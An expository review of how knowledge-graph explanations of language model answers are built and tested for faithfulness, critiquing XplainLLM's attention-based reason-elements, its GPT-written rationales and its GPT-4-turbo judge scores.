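# Knowledge-graph explanations of language model answers: whether they are faithful and how they are tested

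## What a faithful explanation is and what a knowledge graph can add

A knowledge-graph explanation accounts for a language model's answer by pointing to entries in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between entities, such as (steel, made of, metal). Researchers build these explanations mainly for question answering. Part of their appeal is that a reader can look up every fact they mention and check whether it is true. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether those facts had anything to do with the model's answer, which looking them up does not show.

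One question from the test set CommonsenseQA asks where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, with the options waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Suppose that a model correctly picks waterfall and that two explanations come with the answer. The first is that rivers have waterfalls and water drops from a waterfall, so the cup would fill. The second is that the graph facts retrieved for "waterfall" contained more links of certain types than the facts retrieved for any other option. If the model actually scored the options by a weighted count of links, the first explanation sounds sensible but does not describe how the model chose, because the model would still pick waterfall if the fact about dropping water were replaced with any other link of the same type. A developer could use the second explanation, odd as it sounds, to work out what would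 change the answer.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. To show the harm in confusing the two, they described a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst thing to give a judge in that position.

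Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge how faithful an explanation is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Raters can only report whether an explanation convinces them, which is a measure of plausibility. Scoring explanations against human-provided answers has a similar flaw, because those answers reflect what a model should do, and its wrong predictions need explaining as much as its right ones.

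An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

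Jacovi and Goldberg also think researchers should ask how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular neighbourhood of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not. An explanation is far simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks for inputs where the two disagree will find some. Jacovi and Goldberg left others to work out how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

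*RFEval* (2026), a test of written reasoning, notes that there is still no agreed definition of a faithful explanation and uses the model's behaviour as a stand-in. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a criterion that anyone can apply without looking inside the model, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The river question shows why this criterion is appealing. An observer who knows about the link count can predict that deleting enough of waterfall's links will change the answer, while one who has read only about dropping water will wrongly expect the model to stay with waterfall.

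### ConceptNet and CommonsenseQA

A knowledge graph consists of triples, each linking one entity to another through a relation. Many of the experiments on commonsense questions use ConceptNet, which Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe as a graph of the general knowledge behind everyday words, with triples such as (dog, HasA, tail). Version 5.5 had over 21 million links between more than 8 million words and phrases, and a core set of 36 relations such as UsedFor, PartOf and AtLocation. Most of the links come from Wiktionary, but much of the everyday material comes from the crowdsourcing project Open Mind Common Sense and from online games designed to collect common knowledge. A node normally stands for a word in all its senses, so a search for "lead" the metal can bring back facts about another meaning of "lead".

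Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built the 12,247 questions in *CommonsenseQA* from ConceptNet. They took a source concept, such as river, and three target concepts that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, such as waterfall, bridge and valley by AtLocation. A crowd worker then wrote one question for each target that made the other two wrong. The worker added a fourth option from ConceptNet with the same relation to the source, and made up a fifth.

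The triple behind a question therefore need not be the reason for its answer, even for a person. Four of the five options in the river question have the same relation to river. The fact that waterfalls are found on rivers is in the graph and sounds like a good reason, but it cannot explain why a model preferred waterfall to bridge. The workers also never saw the relation, and they often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple but is about social convention.

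A model also doesn't need the graph to do well. In 2018, the best model that Talmor and colleagues tested reached 56% accuracy, against 89% for people. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), Luo, Zhao and colleagues measured 91% for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, without any graph. So whenever a graph fact is offered as the source of an answer, the answer may instead have come from the model's memory, meaning what it knows from training.

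### Three kinds of system

How a graph fact could affect an answer depends on what is being explained.

A language model without a knowledge graph receives only the question and the options, as text. Someone may then use a graph's entities and relations to describe what the model did. Such an explanation is graph-grounded because its statements refer to the graph, but the model received no triples as input. The explanation can be faithful only if something inside the model plays the role that a triple in the explanation describes.

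A combined model takes in the graph directly. In *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a text encoder, which is a language model, turns the question and one answer option into a list of numbers. The system then finds the words of the question and option in ConceptNet and retrieves a subgraph, the part of the graph on paths of up to two links between them. It keeps the 200 nodes that a language model scores as most relevant and adds a node that represents the question and option together. A graph encoder turns this subgraph into numbers by repeatedly updating each node from its neighbours, using attention weights to set how much each neighbour counts. A small network combines the text encoder's output, the state of the added node and a summary of the whole subgraph into one score. The system scores every option this way and chooses the one with the highest score.

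Explanations of combined models usually come from the graph encoder. XplainLLM, for instance, bases its written explanations on the graph nodes with the highest attention weights. Aglionby and Teufel (2022) argue in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* that explanations from the graph encoder alone must be incomplete, because the text encoder also helps choose the answer and the selected nodes never show its contribution.

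The graph encoder may contribute less than it appears to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, built a model close to the link-counting one in the river example. They replaced the graph encoder with a component that gives each link a number between 0 and 1, based only on its relation and the types of its two nodes (for example, whether a node comes from the question or the option). The system sums these numbers across the subgraph and adds the total to the text encoder's score. The component has about 3,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in the graph part of QA-GNN. On CommonsenseQA, the system reached 74.5% accuracy, against 73.4% for QA-GNN and 68.7% for the text encoder without a graph.

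Equal accuracy does not prove that QA-GNN counts links, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways. But when Wang and colleagues pruned QA-GNN and two similar models, they found that they could remove the numbers that identify each node's concept to the graph encoder without losing accuracy. This makes it hard to believe an explanation in which the graph encoder used the meaning of "waterfall". If QA-GNN does count links, an explanation that shows this would be implausible but faithful. Aglionby and Teufel consider such explanations useful because developers can learn from them that something in the model may need changing.

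The remaining kind of system is a pipeline that searches the graph, writes the facts it finds into a prompt, and gives them to a language model along with the question. In the system of Luo and colleagues, a small model proposes ten paths through the graph, each with a tentative answer, and a larger general model reads them all and decides on the final answer. The larger model can rely on the paths or ignore them and answer from memory, and its text may look the same either way.

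### Three claims under one word

Papers on pipelines often use "faithful" in a different sense from Jacovi and Goldberg. The word covers at least three different claims.

The weakest sense of "faithful" is that the explanation's statements are in the graph. *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) calls its plans faithful because the graph contains the relations they use. Luo and colleagues count a reasoning path as faithful if they can find it in the graph. Their system scores 100%, but its design almost guarantees this, because it blocks every word that would not continue a path in the graph while its small model writes.

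When the block was lifted, the rate of correct answers on one set of complex questions hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers still came with a path that exists in the graph. For example, when the model was asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, it correctly answered Mobile, but its stated path gave his birthplace as Tampa, so the answer did not come from that path. With the block in place, the path also gives Mobile. The explanation is now true and faithful to the graph, but the 100% score doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model, meaning that the answer depends on the path.

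*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a somewhat different score. An answer earns 1 if the graph search found it, 0.5 if the model had to complete a partial result from memory, and 0 if the model answered from memory alone. This score at least measures where the answer came from, but only by recording which route the program took, without changing any facts.

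Another claim is that the text follows from the retrieved facts. *Ragas* (2023), a set of automatic measures for systems that retrieve documents before answering, calls an answer faithful if a reader could infer its claims from the retrieved material. A language model checks this. The check catches invented statements, but it only compares the answer with the retrieved material and doesn't test why the answering model gave that answer.

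The strongest claim is that the facts influenced the model's answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to distinguish this from support. A model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin. It answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and cited the document because it agreed. The output and the degree of support are the same either way. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Of the three claims, only this causal one is about the model, and it is what "faithful" means when used without "to the graph".

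### Interventions

To test the causal claim someone has to change something. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input, the graph or the model's internal state that shows whether the answer changes with it. For a single triple *t* in a subgraph *G*, the plainest version compares two runs:

effect of *t* on an option = P(option | question, *G*) − P(option | question, *G* without *t*)

If the difference is well above zero, the triple was helping that option. In the usual notation, do(X = x) marks a value that an experimenter sets rather than one that someone only observes. The distinction matters for general knowledge because well-known facts tend to be both in ConceptNet and in the text on which language models train. A model will therefore do well on questions whose facts are in the graph even if it doesn't use the graph, so the correlation is not evidence that it does. Deleting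 the fact from the graph separates the two sources because it leaves the model's memory unchanged. *When to Trust* (2026) applies this reasoning to graph paths in a prompt, with altered paths as the treatment and changes in the output as the effect.

Unlike free text, a knowledge graph stores facts as separate items, so an experimenter can delete one, or replace Mobile with Tampa, and leave the rest unchanged. The experimenter edits the subgraph in a combined model and the prompt in a pipeline. A language model alone has no triple to delete, so the experimenter must change the question or the model's internal state.

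The results can still be ambiguous. If the answer stays the same after a triple is removed, the model may not have used that triple, or it may have relied on another fact or its own memory instead. Wallat and colleagues allow for this second possibility. They hold that when relevant information in a cited document is altered, a faithful model should either change its answer or reach the same answer by another route. If the answer changes, the edit may have made the input so strange that the model failed for an unrelated reason. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which tests written intermediate steps, reduces this ambiguity by using tasks where a fixed rule computes the answer from those steps, so every edit has one correct consequence.

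A comparison run is also needed, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found with citations to text passages in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead. This happened for 14.0% of the cited statements on one set of Wikipedia questions, and for 9.1% and 14.8% on two others. It never happened without the four copied words. Wallat and colleagues had reported 57% for a similar test, but they used a different model and counted only the cases where the old statement reappeared in the new answer.

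In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of that passage. The rate was between 79% and 90%, but the model cited the passage every time in a comparison run without the planted words, so the high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations. Even the sound version of the experiment tests only the citation, not whether the name Heath Ledger came from the article or from the model's memory. To find that out, someone would have to change the name in the article and ask again.

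## How XplainLLM turns graph nodes into reasons

At least two large datasets, CoS-E (about 9,500 explanations) and ECQA (about 11,000), contain people's explanations of why an answer to a CommonsenseQA question is right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *XplainLLM* to explain why a model gave its answer, right or wrong. When they compare the three datasets, they mark only their own as matching a model's reasoning. Whether it does depends on how they produced the explanations.

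XplainLLM covers two language models, RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, turns text into numbers, while Llama-3-8B writes text and has eight billion parameters. Chen and colleagues first trained both models further on CommonsenseQA's training questions. The XplainLLM dataset has 24,204 instances, or two for each of the 12,102 questions in the version of CommonsenseQA that Yasunaga and colleagues also used.

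Each XplainLLM instance contains the question and options, the correct answer, the model's answer and 50 reason-elements, which are the graph nodes with the highest attention weights. It also has a "why-choose" explanation of the chosen option (about 95 words), a "why-not" explanation of the other options (about 86 words), and a debugger-score, a set of grades from GPT-4-turbo.

XplainLLM finds the reason-elements with a technique from *LMExplainer* (2023), a method by the same four researchers and two others. An earlier release of the dataset, also called *XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered only RoBERTa-large.

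### Choosing 200 nodes

Like QA-GNN, the method begins by retrieving a subgraph from ConceptNet, using a version with 799,273 nodes and about 2.5 million links. Many of the retrieved nodes have little to do with the question. Yasunaga and colleagues give an example that includes "holiday" and "river bank", which are off-topic, and "human" and "place", which are too general to help. When they allowed three links instead of two, they retrieved more than 400 nodes per question on average.

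To reduce the number of graph nodes, the system appends each node's name to the question and answer. The language model turns the combined text into a list of numbers, which a small network converts into a relevance score between 0 and 1. The system keeps the 200 highest-scoring nodes and the links between them.

This step is probably the best argument that the reason-elements are connected to the language model, because the model's scores determine which nodes can appear in the explanation. But the score measures how well a word goes with the question, and a word can score as relevant without the model using it to choose an answer. The cut is also relative, so if only 30 of the retrieved nodes are related to the question, the other 170 places go to unrelated nodes.

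### How attention ranks the nodes

The 200 nodes then go through a graph attention network, the kind of graph encoder that QA-GNN uses. It updates each node's list of numbers five times, once in each of its five layers. In every layer it computes an attention weight for each pair of linked nodes:

α_ij = exp(a(h_i, h_j)) / Σ_l exp(a(h_i, h_l))

Here *i* is the node that the layer is updating, and *j* is one of its neighbours. The lists of numbers for the two nodes at that layer are h_i and h_j. The function *a*, which the network learns in training, takes two such lists and returns a score. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of that score, so the result is always positive. The sum Σ_l runs over all of *i*'s neighbours, including *j*. This way of turning scores into shares of a whole is called a softmax.

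Suppose a node has three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Now suppose the scores are −8, −9 and −10 because the network has learned that none of the three neighbours is useful. The weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, since a softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The weights always sum to 1, even when every neighbour is irrelevant, so some node always ranks highest. If a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour gets a weight of 1 whatever its score.

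The weight is also only one of the things that determine a neighbour's influence. Each layer updates node *i* as follows:

new h_i = σ(Σ_j α_ij W f_m(h_j, u_i, r_ij)) + h_i

The small network f_m produces a message from the neighbour's list h_j, the type of node *i* (u_i) and the relation between the two nodes (r_ij). *W* is a table of learned numbers that transforms the message, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to the result, which lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. The last term adds the node's old list back in, so some information passes through the layer without being scaled by an attention weight.

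If each transformed message were a single number, a neighbour with an attention weight of 0.67 and a message of 0.1 would contribute 0.067 to the sum. A neighbour with a weight of 0.09 and a message of 5 would contribute 0.45, almost seven times as much, but an explanation based on attention would rank it last.

Reading the weights as importance raises two further problems. By the last layer, a node's list contains information from nodes up to five links away, so a high weight on "enraged" may have little to do with the concept of being enraged. The formula also gives a weight to each pair of linked nodes, but the explanation requires one number per node. Chen and colleagues say only that they map the attention features to their nodes and select the nodes with the highest scores.

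In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues criticise explanations based on the attention weights inside language models, because layers interact in complicated ways and the weights may not match how much each word matters to the model's reasoning. The same criticism seems to apply to a five-layer graph network. Comparing the effect of deleting a top-ranked node with that of deleting a low-ranked one would be a direct check, but neither paper reports this comparison.

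### Which model gives the answer

The system computes the probability of each option from the text and the graph together:

P(a|q) ∝ exp(MLP(H_LM, h_K, α_K))

P(a|q) is the probability of option *a* given question *q*. H_LM is the language model's output for the question and the option. *K* is the number of layers, here five, so h_K stands for the nodes' lists after the last layer and α_K for the attention weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small trained network that turns these inputs into one score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, the system applies another softmax, dividing the exponential of each option's score by the sum of the exponentials for all the options.

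RoBERTa-large on its own has no h_K or α_K, so Chen and colleagues had to train a graph network and combine its output with the language model's. The answer they explain comes from this combined model rather than from RoBERTa-large alone. QA-GNN, whose design they follow, was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than its text encoder alone, so the two must have answered at least 4.7% of the questions differently.

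That is a problem because Chen and colleagues present the reason-elements as an account of how RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B reason, not just of how the combined model works. They say their method maps the language model's reasoning to the graph's features, but nothing in the formula makes those features match what the language model does. The whole system is trained to answer correctly, and the graph network could improve the answers by supplying what the language model lacks. In that case, the highest-ranked nodes would be a better guide to what RoBERTa-large was missing than to how it reasoned.

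H_LM also feeds directly into the score, so the text can determine the answer regardless of what the graph contains. In *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues describe graph encoders whose output diverges from the combined model's prediction. They attribute spurious explanations partly to poor alignment between the language model and the graph.

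### Writing the reasons

The system now has a ranked list of words and phrases. A second language model, GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4-turbo, which had no part in answering the question, turns the list into prose.

The prompt for the why-choose text contains the question, the options, the predicted answer and the top reason-elements in order. It leaves out the attention weights, the options' probabilities and the relations. If the graph network had used the triple (steel, made of, metal), for example, the writing model might receive only the word "steel" and would have to infer how steel related to the answer. The explanation therefore refers to entities in the graph, but the connections it describes come from the writing model.

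XplainLLM then prompts the writing model for "concise explanations for why each reason-element supports" the predicted choice. This assumes that each element did support the choice, which attention weights cannot show. The weights are always positive, so a node that lowered the option's score can have as high a weight as one that raised it. An element may also have made no difference, but the prompt leaves out that possibility. The 2023 version took a similar approach, using a sentence pattern that began with "since".

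For the why-not explanation, the writing model receives the why-choose text it produced and the options that the model being explained rejected. It has to explain why that model makes those options less likely, but it gets no information about how that model scored them.

Human reviewers then read every explanation and sent back any with inaccuracies or discrepancies for rewriting. Chen and colleagues say this ensures clarity and relevance in line with human understanding. It may well do so, but the reviewers had no more access to the explained model's computation than the model that wrote the explanations did. A faithful explanation could have looked wrong to them if, for example, it reported that the model gave its highest weight to an irrelevant word for no apparent reason. Jacovi and Goldberg object to having people judge faithfulness for this reason, and here the reviewers' judgements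 also changed the text.

In an example from the 2023 version, the question is what the music was like for people who danced to it, and the model correctly chose "enjoyable". The top elements were "play_mozart", "listening_to_classical_music", "together", "abnd" and "dancefest". The writing model wrote that the first two suggest high-quality music and that "together" and "dancefest" suggest a festive occasion, so the music was probably enjoyable. It left out "abnd", which is not a word. Most readers would accept this explanation, though the system's evidence for it was no better than its evidence for the next example.

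### The "unfeeling" instance

In Chen and colleagues' example of a correct prediction, John cared for Lucy but had trouble expressing it. This disturbed Lucy, and the model had to choose what she felt he was. It correctly chose "unfeeling" over "being mean", "negligence", "disinterest" and "misunderstood".

Its five highest-ranked reason-elements were "enraged", "delay", "abiogenesis", "sneerer" and "helpable". Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter. The next two were "begrudge" and "mollify". The writing model conceded that the top five "seem unrelated at first" and then set about relating them:

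| Reason-element | Use in the why-choose text | Use in the why-not explanation |
|---|---|---|
| enraged | Hints at strong negative emotion, which possibly led the model to associate less expressed emotion with "unfeeling" | Points to emotional complexity rather than disregard, so not "negligence" |
| delay | Named in the opening list only | None |
| abiogenesis | Named in the opening list only | None |
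| sneerer | Indicates derision, which the model might link to John's apparent lack of feeling | Might suggest "misunderstood", but "unfeeling" fits better |
| helpable | Suggests a situation that needs improvement, as Lucy's does | None |

The prompt asked for a reason for each of the five elements, but the writing model gave none for two of them. The reasons it did give are guesses, worded with "possibly" in one and "might" in another. They also fit the answer, "unfeeling", rather badly, since someone who is enraged is full of feeling. A sneerer is a better match for "being mean", yet the why-not explanation rejects that option because the reason-elements "don't directly associate with malicious intent". If the model had chosen "being mean", the same elements would have been easier to present as reasons.

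That is a serious weakness, because an explanation should depend on what the model being explained did. The writing model had the answer and a prompt to find support for it, and it could probably have found support for any of the five options.

The bare list may be more informative than the prose. If the graph network did give its highest weights to "enraged" and "abiogenesis", the list accurately records those weights, and a developer who saw it would have good reason to suspect a fault. The retrieval step might be returning irrelevant nodes, or the network might not be using the nodes' meanings at all, as Wang and colleagues' pruning of QA-GNN and similar models suggests. The written explanation makes such faults harder to notice because it presents the list as a train of thought about emotions.

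GPT-4-turbo nevertheless gave the instance 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, along with 3 for completeness and 4 for accuracy.

In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which contradicting a faithful explanation should shift the model's prediction. In this instance, one could add to the question that John never sneered at anybody and see whether "unfeeling" became less likely. It is hard to think of a sentence that would test "abiogenesis" in the same way.

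Chen and colleagues also print an instance with a wrong prediction. Asked what parents tell a child to do on the weekend, the model chose "clean room" instead of the correct answer, "go out to play". The top elements were "place_baseball", "asleep", "subway", "ups" and "mentors". In the why-choose text, baseball suggests activities that require cleaning up afterwards, the subway could symbolise daily routines, and "ups" might relate to picking things up. Of the five options, baseball fits "go out to play" best, but the writing model used it as a reason for cleaning.

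This explanation scored 1 out of 5 for faithfulness, though the writing model made it in much the same way as the "unfeeling" one, by linking unrelated words to the chosen answer through loose associations. The obvious difference is that the chosen answer was wrong this time.

Odd reason-elements appear in other examples too. In 2023, Chen and colleagues classified 100 random examples from the test set, with overlapping categories allowed. The reason-elements were useful for the explanation in 69 examples and irrelevant to it in 31, and in 12 the model that wrote the explanation drew on other knowledge. Reviewers had read every explanation in the dataset, so they evidently accepted some with irrelevant reason-elements.

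The elements were irrelevant in 20 of the 74 examples where the model had answered correctly and in 11 of the 26 where it had not. Chen and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the reason-elements contribute to the model's performance. The gap could easily be due to chance, because the sample has so few wrong answers. Even a reliable gap would not show that the model used the elements, because the topics ConceptNet covers well tend to be ones a language model already knows from training.

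### Explaining GPT-4 with other models' explanations

All of this requires access to the language model's internal numbers, which the makers of closed models such as GPT-4 do not provide. For these models, Chen and colleagues' framework instead looks up explanations of RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B in the finished dataset and gives them to the closed model as examples to follow.

The framework uses an embedding model to turn the new question and its options into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It compares this list with the stored list for every instance in XplainLLM using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and selects the closest matches (five in the main experiments). If a match has explanations for more than one model, the framework takes the one with the highest debugger-score, and users can decide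 how much faithfulness, completeness and accuracy count towards that choice. The selected explanations go into the prompt, and GPT-4 answers the new question and explains its answer in the same manner.

In this procedure, GPT-4 imitates texts that another model wrote about attention weights in graph networks attached to two other models. No step examines GPT-4's computation or retrieves a subgraph for the new question.

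Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the question "Where do you buy tickets at a ticket booth for games?" Without the stored examples, GPT-4-turbo chose "amusement park", because such parks have games that require tickets. With them, it correctly chose "fairgrounds" and listed five "reasoning elements": "entertainment_venues", "public_gathering_spots", "recreational_area", "ticket_purchases" and "game_access". According to the explanation, these elements together guided the model to its answer.

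The five elements have underscores like ConceptNet nodes, but no graph network selected them for GPT-4. GPT-4 may have made them up to match the format of the examples, or copied them from a stored explanation. Copying is plausible because Chen and colleagues took the 20 questions for their tests of the framework from XplainLLM itself, and they do not mention excluding a question's own entry from the search. If the search returned that entry, the prompt would have contained another model's answer to the same question and an explanation of that answer.

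The two runs also serve as a rough intervention. When the framework added stored explanations to the prompt, the answer changed from "amusement park" to "fairgrounds". GPT-4's explanation attributes the new answer to the five elements and doesn't mention the stored explanations. If the stored explanations did cause the change, GPT-4's explanation is unfaithful, but one pair of runs cannot rule out random variation in GPT-4's output.

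## What XplainLLM's quality scores measure

Chen and colleagues offer two sets of scores as evidence that XplainLLM's explanations are good. One comes from a questionnaire that people and language models filled in for 20 explanations. The other is the debugger-score, which GPT-4-turbo gave to the instances in the dataset. Most of the scores are high, but none came from rerunning the explained model.

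### Twenty explanations and seven statements

Three experts and 50 crowd workers rated the explanations. The experts had at least three years of research experience in natural language processing, and the crowd workers were native English speakers with at least a high school education. For each explanation, the raters received the question, the options, the model's answer and the why-choose and why-not texts. They marked seven statements as 1 (disagree), 2 (neutral) or 3 (agree). GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 filled in the same questionnaire.

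Chen and colleagues divided each mark by three to get a score. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.33, and a neutral mark gives 0.67, although they describe the scale as running from 0 to 1.

| The explanation is ... | Experts | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good overall | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| understandable | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| trustworthy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
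| satisfying | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| detailed enough | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| complete | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| accurate | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

*LMExplainer* and XplainLLM print the same table of ratings, so together they provide evidence from only one study. *LMExplainer* names RoBERTa-large as the explained model and gives its accuracy as 77.97%. But the paper's component comparison shows that RoBERTa-large reaches that accuracy only with ConceptNet attached, and scores 74.28% without it. The raters therefore judged explanations of answers from RoBERTa-large and ConceptNet combined. The table has no ratings for Llama-3-8B, the model used for half of XplainLLM's instances.

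The accuracy rating in the last row measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Raters were asked whether they agreed that the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making, but Chen and colleagues define the rating as "whether the explanations align with the evaluator's knowledge or expectations". The raters had no attention weights or option probabilities, so they could judge only plausibility.

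The lowest levels of the trust and understandability ratings use the same wording. Both describe an explanation that is "unclear or contains overly complex terms or convoluted sentences", so a rater who found the prose convoluted had reason to mark it down on both. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between the two ratings and suggest that people trusted the model's output more as they understood the explanations better. Some of that correlation may come from the shared wording.

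More trust is not always better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made participants more likely to submit the model's answer as their own, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, 17.2% of participants' answers were correct, a lower share than when it gave no explanation.

### Ratings follow the correctness of the answer

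In the 2023 version of the study, Chen and colleagues split the crowd workers' ratings by whether the model had answered correctly. Understandability averaged 0.91 for correct answers and 0.74 for wrong ones. Accuracy averaged 0.87 for correct answers and 0.64, slightly below neutral, for wrong ones. The raters could easily tell which answers were correct, because these are commonsense questions and the raters could see which option the model had chosen.

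Faithfulness need not fall in this way. Suppose a model scores options by counting graph links, as in the river example, and wrongly answers "bridge" because it has more links than "waterfall". An explanation that attributes the answer to the link count is just as faithful as it would have been if the model had answered "waterfall". But raters who score an explanation by how well it fits their own knowledge would give it a lower score.

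However, the gap is based on very few cases. If each of the 20 explanations received the same number of ratings, only two or three could have been for wrong answers, since the scores of 0.87 and 0.64 average to 0.84 overall. The understandability averages give the same estimate. Those two or three explanations might have scored badly because of their particular wording.

In a larger sample, some correct answers had unfaithful reasoning and some wrong answers had faithful reasoning, though correctness and faithfulness may still be related. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label over 1,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by four language models. The specialists labelled the reasoning faithful for 605 of the 790 correct answers (77%) and 189 of the 393 wrong ones (48%).

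Some of the drop in XplainLLM's ratings for wrong answers could therefore reflect a real drop in faithfulness. But Shen and colleagues' specialists could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they also judged from the text, looking for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided justification. A wrong answer may have made them more suspicious of the steps leading to it.

### How GPT-4-turbo assigns a debugger-score

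The debugger-score consists of three ratings that GPT-4-turbo gives an explanation, for faithfulness, completeness and accuracy, each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Chen and colleagues prompt GPT-4-turbo to act as a debugger with expertise in how a model's parameters influence its decisions, and they give it the question, the options, the model's answer and the explanation. In the prompt, they define faithfulness as whether the explanation accurately represents the computational processes behind the answer, and they advise against overly strict judgments.

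The definition of faithfulness in the prompt is a reasonable one, but GPT-4-turbo has no means of applying it. It doesn't receive the explained model's internal numbers, and no step of the procedure removes a graph node or changes the question to see whether the answer changes. Written as a function, the score is

s = J(q, A, y, E)

where *q* is the question, *A* the set of options, *y* the model's answer and *E* the explanation. *J* stands for the judge, GPT-4-turbo. The explained model does not appear among the inputs. Suppose that two models both answer "waterfall", one because of a triple about falling water and the other because of a link count. If the same explanation about falling water accompanies both answers, the judge receives identical inputs and has no basis for scoring them differently, although the explanation is faithful to only one of the models.

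Chen and colleagues say the score measures how well an explanation aligns with a "perfect" version of the explained model. An accurate explanation of a wrong answer should therefore score poorly, because it would align badly with a model that makes no errors. *LMExplainer* uses a closely related judge and explicitly ties its scores to correctness. Its prompt to GPT-4-turbo equates a score of 1 with the model having 0% accuracy and a score of 5 with 100%.

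*LMExplainer* also reports a test of this judge. With a threshold of 3, the judge's faithfulness and accuracy scores separated the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones every time. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the judge helps users decide when to trust a prediction, and it may be useful for that. But the result is also a reason to doubt that the faithfulness score measures faithfulness, because a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones is probably measuring whether the answer is right.

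GPT-4-turbo's comments support the same conclusion. It gave a faithfulness score of 1 to the explanation of why parents would tell a child to clean a room, on the grounds that the text attributed abstract thought to a model that uses only statistical patterns. That criticism applies equally to the explanation of the correct answer "unfeeling", but that explanation received a 4.

Chen and colleagues used the debugger-score again to test their framework for closed models, which adds stored explanations to the prompt as examples. Five language models answered 20 questions with and without these examples, and the resulting explanations were scored. Faithfulness scores rose by about 0.12 on average but fell for two of the models. With so few questions and such mixed results, this is weak evidence that the examples improve even the debugger-score. The score also helps decide which stored explanations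 go into the prompt, so GPT-4-turbo was partly scoring imitations of explanations it had already scored highly.

### What agreement between judges can show

Chen and colleagues' best argument for their scores is that different raters agree. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.70 between the experts and GPT-3.5, 0.60 between the experts and GPT-4, and 0.66 between the two language models. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean they have no such relationship.) One expert commented that the reasoning remained transparent even when the prediction was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models can evaluate explanations much as experts do, and that the agreement supports the explanations' credibility.

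The correlations support a modest version of the first conclusion, that GPT-3.5 could save experts some time when a developer wants to know roughly which explanations they would like. But agreement shows only that the raters are responding to something in common, not what it is. Two raters who gave 3 to every explanation of a correct answer and 1 to all the others would agree perfectly. XplainLLM's raters could all see the answer but not how the model had computed it.

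Human and model raters can also both respond to length. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) examined explanations of why a system recommended an item. Longer explanations received higher ratings from both people (a rank correlation of 0.46) and language models (0.51), and so did explanations that were harder to read. A shared preference for long, difficult text would raise the agreement between people and models without making either a better judge of the system.

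In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), people and language models rated the same explanations of a machine-learning system's predictions. The two groups' ratings of satisfaction and completeness differed significantly.

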